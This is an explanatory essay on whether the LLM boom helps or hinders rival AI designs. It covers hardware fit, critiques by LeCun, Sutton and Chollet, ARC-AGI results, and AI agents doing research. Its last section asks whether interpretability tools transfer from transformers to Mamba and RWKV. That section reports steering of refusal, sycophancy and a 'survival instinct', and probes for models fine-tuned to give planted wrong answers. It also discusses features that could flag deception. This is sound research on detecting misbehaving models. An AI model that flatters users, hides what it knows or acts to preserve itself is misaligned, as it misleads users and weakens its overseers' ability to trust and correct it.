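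Not all developers have switched to hybrids. MiniMax, a Chinese company, released large hybrid models in 2025 but returned to full attention for its later M2 models. The Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* gives reliability as the reason for using full attention in M2.5. Other developers have reduced the computation that attention requires, for instance by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones.

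### Diffusion models fit the chips better than expected

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an example of a method that might be better in the long run but could lose to transformers because it lacks efficient hardware. Later evidence suggests that chips are a smaller obstacle for diffusion than they were for Mamba. Most diffusion language models are transformers inside, so they already consist of matrix multiplications.

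Diffusion language models can use the chips more fully than an ordinary LLM does. Suppose an ordinary LLM has 10 billion parameters, each taking up two bytes. To generate one token, an H100 must read all 20 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 6 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only about 0.02 milliseconds. A diffusion model of the same size that works on 32 positions at once needs about 0.65 milliseconds of arithmetic per pass, which the chip can do while it waits for memory. This helps most when a chip serves one person, because a company with many customers can keep the chip busy with an ordinary LLM by processing their requests together.

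Software hasn't been much of a barrier either. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists the models that this free program could run on the day of their release. In February 2026 the list included LLaDA 2.1, Ant Group's diffusion language model with 100 billion parameters. The higher cost of training diffusion models is still an obstacle, but it comes more from the method than from the chips.

### Has the alternative won, or have LLMs absorbed it?

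Recurrent layers have arguably succeeded. They make up three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5, and two university researchers developed the idea behind the ones in Nemotron. Chip companies now fund more work on them, including Nvidia, which funded *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) and employs all its authors. Nvidia would have little reason to fund this work if it wanted to protect attention from competition.

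Little else has changed. Hybrids learn from the same text, go through the same training stages and run in the same data centers. Attention still does a job that recurrent layers do badly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers help construct the query, while attention performs the lookup. The model therefore depends on both, and the recurrent layers do more than save memory.

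LLM developers could adopt state-space layers easily because these layers take the same kind of input as attention layers and produce the same kind of output. An engineer can swap one for the other and keep the rest of the model. Engineers can't do this with a system that learns by acting in the world, or with one that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. So the success of hybrids, which use both kinds of layer, is good evidence that the boom funds alternatives similar to transformers, but weak evidence about very different ones.

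A public bet between two AI researchers depends on the same distinction. Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people bet play money, Frankle's chance of winning stood at 64% in April 2026. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98% in October 2025, but only 19 people had answered it.

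Part of the gap may come from doubt about the rules. One person asked on Manifold whether hybrids such as Jamba would count as transformers, and nobody gave a definite answer. Another reported Rush's view that a mixture-of-experts model counts if its experts are transformers. If the judges also count hybrids, Frankle should win easily. If they don't, they will need to know how the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work, which those companies keep secret.

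### Designs that fit badly

GPUs are much less suited to symbolic search. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction at once. If half the group needs a different instruction, the chip runs the two instructions one after the other. A program search in which all 32 candidates need different operations could therefore run at about 1/32 of full speed.

CPUs handle this kind of branching well and are cheap and plentiful, so researchers can still do symbolic search. But they don't gain much from the enormous sums companies spend on speeding up matrix multiplication. Chollet's version should gain more, because it uses a neural network to suggest each step, and that network can run on a GPU.

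Spiking networks can use very little energy because their artificial neurons are inactive most of the time. Ordinary matrix multiplication loses this advantage because it processes the inactive neurons too. If 2% of the neurons are active at a given moment, only one operation in 50 is useful. Brain-inspired chips avoid this waste by calculating only when a pulse arrives. But few companies will pay to develop such chips until spiking networks are useful, and researchers can't easily make spiking networks useful without better chips.

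Hooker thought that money would remain the main obstacle for hardware such as brain-inspired chips, which has no immediate market. She noted that chips based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop, and doubted that even DARPA's $1.5 billion microelectronics program would be enough. AI companies have become far richer since 2020, but their money also keeps improving the established chips that brain-inspired ones have to beat.

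In 2024 Etched, a Californian start-up, announced Sohu, a chip designed to run only transformers. Etched argued that a chip could run transformers much faster if it gave up the ability to run anything else, including recurrent networks. If such chips became common, other designs would cost a good deal more per calculation than transformers, as Hooker feared.

The spread of hybrid models makes that outcome less likely, since a chip that can't run recurrent layers can't run Qwen3.5 as designed. Chips take two to three years to develop, so a company that committed to pure attention in 2024 would have been selling its chip just as many of the leading open models moved away from pure attention. Rapid change in LLMs therefore somewhat protects other designs, because it gives buyers a reason to prefer flexible chips.

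Researchers also have some influence over what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would create a market for it. That may work for a modest change, such as better support for networks with many inactive connections, but it seems less likely to work for a chip with no commercial use.

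### Renting the same chips

Developers of alternatives that do suit GPUs can rent the same machines as LLM companies. In June 2026, Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's reinforcement-learning lab, chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Adshead (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer. But its systems are still neural networks, so they can use chips that companies developed largely to sell to LLM developers.

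Such research could get good hardware before the LLM boom. Silver's AlphaGo and its successors ran on Google's TPUs years before ChatGPT. But his employer owned those chips, and a new company with no product could hardly have rented thousands of comparable ones in 2016.

Rental prices are consistent with a boom that makes chips scarce at first and more plentiful later. An hour on an H100 cost as much as $8 when chips were scarcest in 2023, and commonly $2 to $3 by 2025. If Ineffable spent half of its $1.1 billion on computing over three years, it could keep about 5,200 chips running the whole time at $4 an hour, or about 10,500 at $2. A smaller lab is more exposed to price changes because it can't lock in low prices with a long contract. The diffusion study by Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 chip-hours, which would cost $272,000 at $2 an hour, a sum a university group might find, but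 $1.1 million at $8, which it probably couldn't.

Free software lowers the cost further. Besides LLMs, SGLang's list of supported models includes hybrids, diffusion language models and a model that generates video with sound. Gu, Dao and their colleagues have published their code for all three versions of Mamba, so other researchers don't have to write their own. Ai2 also gives away models small enough to study with little computing power. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five hybrids with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with the training code and copies saved partway through training.

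### Ideas that only show their worth at scale

But small experiments may not show whether a new design is good. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the rest, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the missing gains came from switching from older recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Many of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size.

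Suppose a transformer needs 1.5 times as much computing as a new design in a small experiment, and that this ratio is multiplied by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in scale. After five such increases, the transformer would need about 11 times as much. A university group that could afford only the small experiment would see a modest improvement, of the kind that often disappears when someone else tries to repeat it. An idea can also look excellent in a small model and add nothing to a large one.

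If the next important design is like the transformer in this respect, access to many chips will matter more than whether the chips suit it perfectly. State-space models got that access because a rich company wanted them. Gu and Dao tested Mamba with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Nvidia used roughly 1,300 times as much computation to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses 55 billion parameters for each token, on 20 trillion tokens. World-model and reinforcement-learning labs can now pay for large experiments of their own, but nobody has tested program search or spiking networks at anything like that scale.

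## Is a different paradigm still likely to reach AGI first?

The lack of large experiments on program search or spiking networks matters less if LLMs can reach AGI by themselves. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet have made the best-known scientific arguments that they can't, and each has co-founded a lab that would benefit if he is right. LLM-based systems have since contradicted some of the predictions based on these arguments.

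### LeCun on the physical world

An LLM chooses its next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give every candidate a probability. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and a network that must predict a single frame tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities. LeCun's world models therefore predict an abstract summary of an action's results instead of the frames themselves. He thinks LLMs learn about the consequences of actions only from what people write about them.

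He also argues that text contains too little data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) claims that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT. In the usual version of LeCun's calculation, the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 115 trillion bytes. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, or about 80 trillion bytes.

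But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is already condensed. People who are blind from birth reach normal intelligence with far less data, although they can also learn through touch and movement. And the leading LLMs now train on images as well as text, so they aren't necessarily limited to what text can teach.

In January 2022, LeCun predicted more specifically that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write that down. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year.

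LeCun also argued that mistakes accumulate in long answers. If each token has a small chance of introducing a mistake that the model can't recover from, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. At one fatal mistake per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 tries. The arithmetic is correct, but models that reason at length can go back and fix mistakes. A model that fixed 999 of every 1,000 would get the same answer right 99% of the time. The long proofs of 2026 are hard to explain if mistakes accumulate as LeCun expected.

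Yann LeCun's present position is narrower. In Seoul in October, he granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But he pointed out that there is still no robot that can do a job without training for it, and no car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, even though a teenager learns to drive in hours.

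That gap is the best evidence LeCun has left. However, world models haven't produced such a robot or car either, so the gap shows that the physical world is difficult but not which approach will master it. Learning from video may not be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the field's future in March 2025. The report's chapter on robots argues that a system can't learn how to act by passively watching video, any more than it can by reading text (AAAI (2025)). The chapter also mentions good work on using LLMs to plan what robots do. AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system might qualify without being able to load a dishwasher.

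### Sutton on learning that never stops

Sutton objects that an LLM stops learning when its training ends, and its parameters then stay fixed while it talks to millions of people. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton said that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a figure best read as "an important part, but a minority".

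Developers have a good reason to keep the parameters fixed. Training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" and points to the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units so that some are always fresh for new learning.

In an experiment that Sutton's group published in 2024, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, and continual backpropagation prevented the decline. Sutton may also be right about forgetting, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured whether the network could still learn new things, not whether it remembered old ones.

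If he is right about LLMs, a system with fixed parameters should do badly when it has to discover the rules of a task as it goes along. ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series Chollet started, measures almost exactly this ability. The system gets a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a set of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

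The table shows how scores on the test's hidden games changed during 2026. In the standard setup, a model can keep only the notes it writes between moves. With stored reasoning, the software also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | With stored reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
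| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first two rows come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the third from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the rest from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In September, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

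In July, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, argued over the two setups. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet failed at simple puzzle games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the test software for discarding the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup for everyone so that scores are comparable.

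Both had a point, but the models learned the rules without anyone changing their parameters during a game, which is the important fact for Sutton's argument. The large gap between the two setups supports part of his view, since a system does much worse when it can't carry forward what it has worked out, but it doesn't have to store that knowledge in its parameters.

This may not work for jobs that last months. Suppose an agent reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day and can hold a million at once. After 250 working days, it has to compress 125 million tokens of experience into one million. An employee changes over a year in ways that are hard to capture in notes, and no ARC game lasts long enough to test whether an LLM can change in the same way.

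### Chollet on new problems

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he thought LLMs mostly retrieve and adapt patterns they have memorized. His first two tests use static puzzles, each with a different rule. The system sees two to six pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

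OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2024. ARC-AGI-2 dropped the puzzles that a program could solve by brute force and usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle. People can solve all of it with no training, but the best entry in the 2025 competition got only 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 results, released on December 4, four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

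Chollet can reply that these systems succeeded by doing what he had recommended. When o3 succeeded, he called it a genuine breakthrough and suggested that it searches through possible chains of reasoning much as a program search looks through possible programs. Later evidence fits his account. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Zeng and colleagues made this process explicit with software that has an LLM write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With two Claude models, the software scored 99% on the public games.

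Those programs also partly support LeCun's view, because they predict the result of an action and are therefore world models. But an LLM wrote them, and if LLMs can supply the missing parts themselves, Chollet was right about what reasoning requires but wrong to call LLMs an off-ramp.

Small systems that don't use an LLM have done surprisingly well on the static puzzles. One with about seven million parameters scored roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Another, CompressARC, learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve, and scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. These systems are very efficient, which is what Chollet cares about, but none can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as an LLM.

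Chollet's supporters still see a gap between current AI and AGI. ARC Prize (2025) wrote last December that AGI would need new ideas, and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether a system can invent something instead of applying what is known. Replacing a beaten test is consistent with the foundation's stated purpose of measuring what is left between AI and AGI. Still, each replacement implies that LLM-based systems can now do what the previous version measured.

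The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to distinguish solving from inventing. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force. ARC Prize's organizers see such results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. LLMs are indeed strongest on such problems, because a computer can check the answer. But mathematicians had long failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have found the proof in its training text. Chollet's claim now applies mainly to problems that nobody has yet formulated, or where there is no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

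### What researchers and companies expect

Critics of LLMs often cite the survey in AAAI's report, in which 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in universities and only 19% in corporate research, although companies build nearly all the largest models. Just over half (53%) were in North America, and a fifth were students.

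Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% figure is based on between 150 and 260 people.

The date matters more because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*), when models that reason at length were only just appearing. In the same survey, 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person. LLMs do use symbolic tools such as proof checkers, but few people would have expected them to get so far while relying mostly on a neural network.

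The answers to the question about scaling are also weaker evidence for other paradigms than they seem, because the respondents didn't say that a different kind of system would reach AGI first. Someone could doubt that scaling alone will reach AGI and still expect an LLM with better memory to get there.

Companies were already much more confident. In January 2025, two months before AAAI published its report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports strong progress toward its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher isn't quite AGI, but it would leave little time for a rival paradigm that hasn't yet been built. OpenAI has an interest in sounding confident, but it has also just met an earlier goal on schedule, an "automated research intern"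 that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

A paradigm very different from LLMs now looks less likely to reach AGI first than it did when Chollet spoke to Patel in 2024. Results since then have mostly gone against LLM critics, and developers have added some of what the critics said LLMs were missing. The case for a different paradigm is strongest where LLMs have been tested least, in physical work and in jobs that take months to learn. LLMs might also help invent the paradigm that replaces them.

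### LLM agents as researchers

If agents built on LLMs can do AI research, the boom could also help alternative approaches by giving small teams the equivalent of extra staff. OpenAI published the most detailed figures in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026). It estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the work of writing code to run finished models.

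Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that take a person three hours each, and checking each of the agent's attempts takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds at 46% of the tasks, the person spends 162 hours doing the failed tasks and 50 hours checking, which saves 29% of the 300 hours. At a success rate of 25%, the saving is 8%. A team working on an unusual design, with few examples for the agent to learn from, might be closer to the lower figure.

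The cost could also be a barrier. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Ineffable could afford that for some of its staff, but hardly any university group could.

Useful agents don't necessarily speed up a whole field. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, attributed the model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

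The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Both statements can be true if AI helps Google finish and release models sooner without much affecting how quickly their abilities improve. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but the situation may have changed since.

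AI agents could speed up every approach without changing which one reaches AGI first. If LLMs were three years from AGI and world models ten, doubling everyone's speed would cut those times to one and a half years and five. LLM companies would probably speed up by more than that, since they have the best agents first and the most chips for experiments. The order would change only if agents found a shortcut that people had missed.

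AI systems have begun to search for alternative architectures. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps Google's researchers design them. In 2025, a team in Shanghai described ASI-ARCH, a system of LLM agents that proposed designs, wrote the code, trained small models and studied the results. It ran 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 hours of GPU time, and the team counted 106 designs that improved on existing ones. At $2 an hour, the GPU time would cost about $40,000, which many university groups could afford. But the team had ASI-ARCH start from a relative of the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and look only for better layers of that kind, so the alternatives it found were close to existing designs.

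### AlexNot, a symbolic system built with Claude's help

A much smaller project used LLMs to help develop a distant alternative to them. Nicky Case, best known for interactive explainers on the web, and Nora Danger built AlexNot, a program-search system with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes the system. Case and Danger wrote the text themselves, while Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code and the research.

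AlexNot looks for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples. Suppose three pairs of grids, each ten cells by ten, all show a picture and its mirror image. A program that listed the colors of the 300 output cells would make no mistakes on these examples, but with ten possible colors it would take about 1,000 bits to write down. "Mirror the grid", chosen from a list of 100 operations, takes about seven. Only the shorter program will work on a new grid. To find it, AlexNot makes random changes to a collection of candidate programs and keeps the better ones. It also uses hand-written pattern detectors to find changes worth trying.

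It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. The winning entry of 2025 cost over 5,000 times as much per puzzle. AlexNot's figure assumes a remarkably low price for computing, about $0.004 per processor-hour, but even at ten times that price, the winning entry would have cost over 500 times as much.

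The score is less impressive than the cost, because Case and Danger could look at the public puzzles while they wrote the pattern detectors, whereas the top entries of 2025 had to solve hidden ones. They tested AlexNot better by combining it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24%. Even if those scores come from different sets of puzzles, AlexNot seems to solve some that NVARC can't. A version of AlexNot also rediscovers known equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements.

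By December AlexNot was far behind Chen's 91.25%. Case and Danger propose that LLMs gradually turn their own skills into programs that people can read and check. They don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. Their project is relevant here because two people outside the large labs were able to build a working alternative that runs on a laptop. They had help from Claude, and nobody knows how much longer the work would have taken without it, or whether they would have tried.

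Many others seem to be doing something similar. The ARC competition received 47 papers in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. The number of new ideas has probably risen much less, because the prize money and publicity also grew, and AI makes it easier to write papers as well as to do research.

### Do agents repeat old ideas?

An agent that learned from existing papers might keep proposing what is already in them. If it made 1,000 suggestions in proportion to the topics at the five large conferences in 2025, about 188 would concern language models and two would concern world models. Such agents could reinforce the field's existing preferences faster than people can.

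Experiments with older models give this worry some support. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked more than 100 language researchers to write or judge research ideas. The judges rated an LLM's ideas as more novel than those of the human experts. But when the LLM produced 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. Judges who aren't looking for the original can also easily mistake an obscure idea for a new one. When Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi later asked experts to look specifically for copying, they found that 24% of 50 AI-written proposals closely followed or borrowed heavily from existing work.

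ASI-ARCH's developers also found that about half the ideas in its best designs came from human papers, and most of the rest from the system's analysis of its own experiments. The second source is encouraging, because an agent that learns from its own results isn't confined to what people have published. The proofs of 2026 also suggest that AI can go beyond published ideas, and they come from far better models than those Si or Gupta and Pruthi could test.

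Repeating old ideas isn't always a fault. Neural networks were already an old idea when AlexNet appeared in 2012, and researchers in the 1980s would have recognized much of its design. An LLM is trained on forgotten papers as well as famous ones, and it has no career to protect. If someone asks it for neglected approaches to learning, it will suggest them. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so what its agents explore depends mostly on what OpenAI wants.

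A harder problem for an agent is judging whether an idea is any good. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a puzzle has a right answer, but some designs show their full advantage only at large scale. An agent that tries 1,000 designs on small models and keeps the top ten could easily discard one as important as the transformer.

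## Do alignment techniques built on transformers work on nearby designs?

If people or agents find a better design than the transformer, developers will need to know whether their alignment techniques still work on it. Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system pursue intended goals, or for checking that it does, and researchers developed nearly all of the current ones on transformers. The question already matters for nearby alternatives, because companies have released hybrids such as Qwen3.5.

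Many techniques should carry over because each layer in both a transformer and Mamba reads a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. A tool that only reads or changes this list can work the same way whether or not the layers use attention. But many studies of transformers explain behavior in terms of particular attention heads (the separate lookups that an attention layer runs side by side), and Mamba has none.

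### Steering vectors

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports one of the first broad tests, on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. The techniques tested included steering, which changes a model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it.

To make a steering vector, researchers collect pairs of prompts that contain the same two-choice question but end with opposite answers, only one of which shows the behavior being studied. For example, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter, average it over each kind of prompt, and subtract the average for the opposite answer from the average for the answer that shows the behavior. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream should make the behavior more likely,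 and subtracting it should make the behavior less likely.

Paulo and his colleagues tested seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a "survival instinct". They compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM. It hardly affected several behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal. Among larger models, RWKV with seven billion parameters responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviors, but more consistently.

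Recurrent models can also be steered through the running summary they carry from one token to the next. The researchers made a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", then added it to RWKV's summary just before the model answered. Asked in English for a story about dogs, RWKV wrote one in French. Steering both the summary and the residual stream had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects.

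*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a direction that controls refusal in a transformer also controls it when mapped into Falcon-Mamba-7B, with weaker results on RWKV-6 and in part of Zamba2-7B, a hybrid. This transfer is better evidence that the models share an internal structure than finding a separate direction in each model would be.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of steering in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They looked for a layer where information seemed to pass through a bottleneck, and found one at layer 20 in the smallest Mamba. They then multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 internal signals by five and another 155 by two. Across seven state-space models, the method raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%.

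These benchmarks test skills such as answering questions and following instructions, so the gains don't show that steering can make a state-space model more honest or more willing to refuse. The evidence for the gains is also uneven. In one check on an instruction-following test, steering layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% improvement that Mohan and his colleagues report elsewhere for the same test. They also say it is unclear whether the method would work on other designs, particularly very large models.

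### The tuned lens and probes

An LLM's last step converts the residual stream, a list of numbers h, into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can apply this step to an earlier layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The results are often poor because early layers represent information differently from the final one. The tuned lens adds a small translator for each layer, which turns h into A·h + b. Researchers train A and b to bring the translated prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. They can then see, for instance, whether a model that gives a wrong answer had assigned the right one a higher probability halfway through.

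Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a three-billion-parameter RWKV model. As in transformers, the translated predictions were better than the untranslated ones at every layer and improved steadily with depth. Mamba's predictions were less accurate than the other models' at the same relative depth, and in the earliest layers the lens mostly returned the input word. The likely reason is that Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read words in and to write them out, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

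A probe is a simple formula for extracting information from a model's internal numbers. It typically multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total separates, for example, true statements from false ones. Alignment researchers hope a probe could show when a model's internal numbers contain the right answer but its output is wrong.

To test this, the same team fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best kind of probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM.

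Those averages combine very different results across tasks. The probe was almost perfect at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but did little better than guessing on squaring and modular arithmetic, in both models. A separate detector that looked for unusual internal activity was slightly worse at spotting Bob's questions in Mamba (0.82) than in the transformer (0.85). The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and a model that learned during ordinary training to deceive people might store the truth in a way that is harder to read.

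### Do different designs learn the same concepts?

A single number in the residual stream rarely has one clear meaning, because networks pack many concepts into the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to separate these concepts. It converts a list of, say, 768 numbers into 24,576 "features", nearly all of which are zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the original list from them. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|f|, where x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction, f is the features, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. People or an LLM can then label each feature from the texts that activate it. If a feature reliably tracked deception, developers could monitor it.

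Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to extract 24,576 features per layer from Mamba-130M and from Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

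To give that figure a baseline, they repeated the search on a second Pythia model that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. The average was 0.76. Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model matched at only 0.81. Replacing the transformer with Mamba therefore made little difference beyond what chance differences in training cause.

However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features for deception and intent to cause harm are presumably complex, so the features that matter most for alignment may be among the harder ones to match, even between two transformers.

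Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a more striking result, but it is weaker evidence. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia and concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a close counterpart in Pythia. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They counted a pair as aligned if it scored above 0.35, but the highest score was 0.41. Two features that were each active on 1,000 tokens would score 0.41 if they shared about 580 of them.

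The researchers chose the 0.35 cutoff after seeing the range of scores, and they had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features would score about 0.35 by chance if each were active on 52% of tokens. Sparse features should be active much less often than that, but a baseline would have shown how high random pairs actually score.

The dictionaries also differed in size, with 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. This gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match, which may have raised the scores. One Mamba feature responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while the closest Pythia feature responded only to the timestamps. Nagaraj and his colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size summary forces it to combine unrelated details, but its smaller dictionary could also explain the mixed feature.

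### Circuits and credit

Two models can represent the same concepts and still use them differently. Researchers use circuit analysis to find the parts of a network that work together on a particular task. They run the model on one text, replace the numbers on a single path with those from a run on a slightly different text, and measure how much the output changes.

A well-known circuit completes repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria", an LLM will often predict "Lopez". In a transformer, one attention head links each word to the word before it, and another uses those links to find the word that followed the earlier "Maria". Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba follows much the same procedure with different parts. A component that blends neighboring tokens combines "Maria" and "Lopez", and the running summary in layer 17 stores the pair.

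Mamba also stores the information one token late, after it has read the word that follows "Lopez". The researchers don't know why. Someone who looked for the pair where a transformer would use it could wrongly conclude that Mamba hadn't stored it. The method of analysis therefore worked on Mamba, but earlier findings about where transformers handle information didn't apply.

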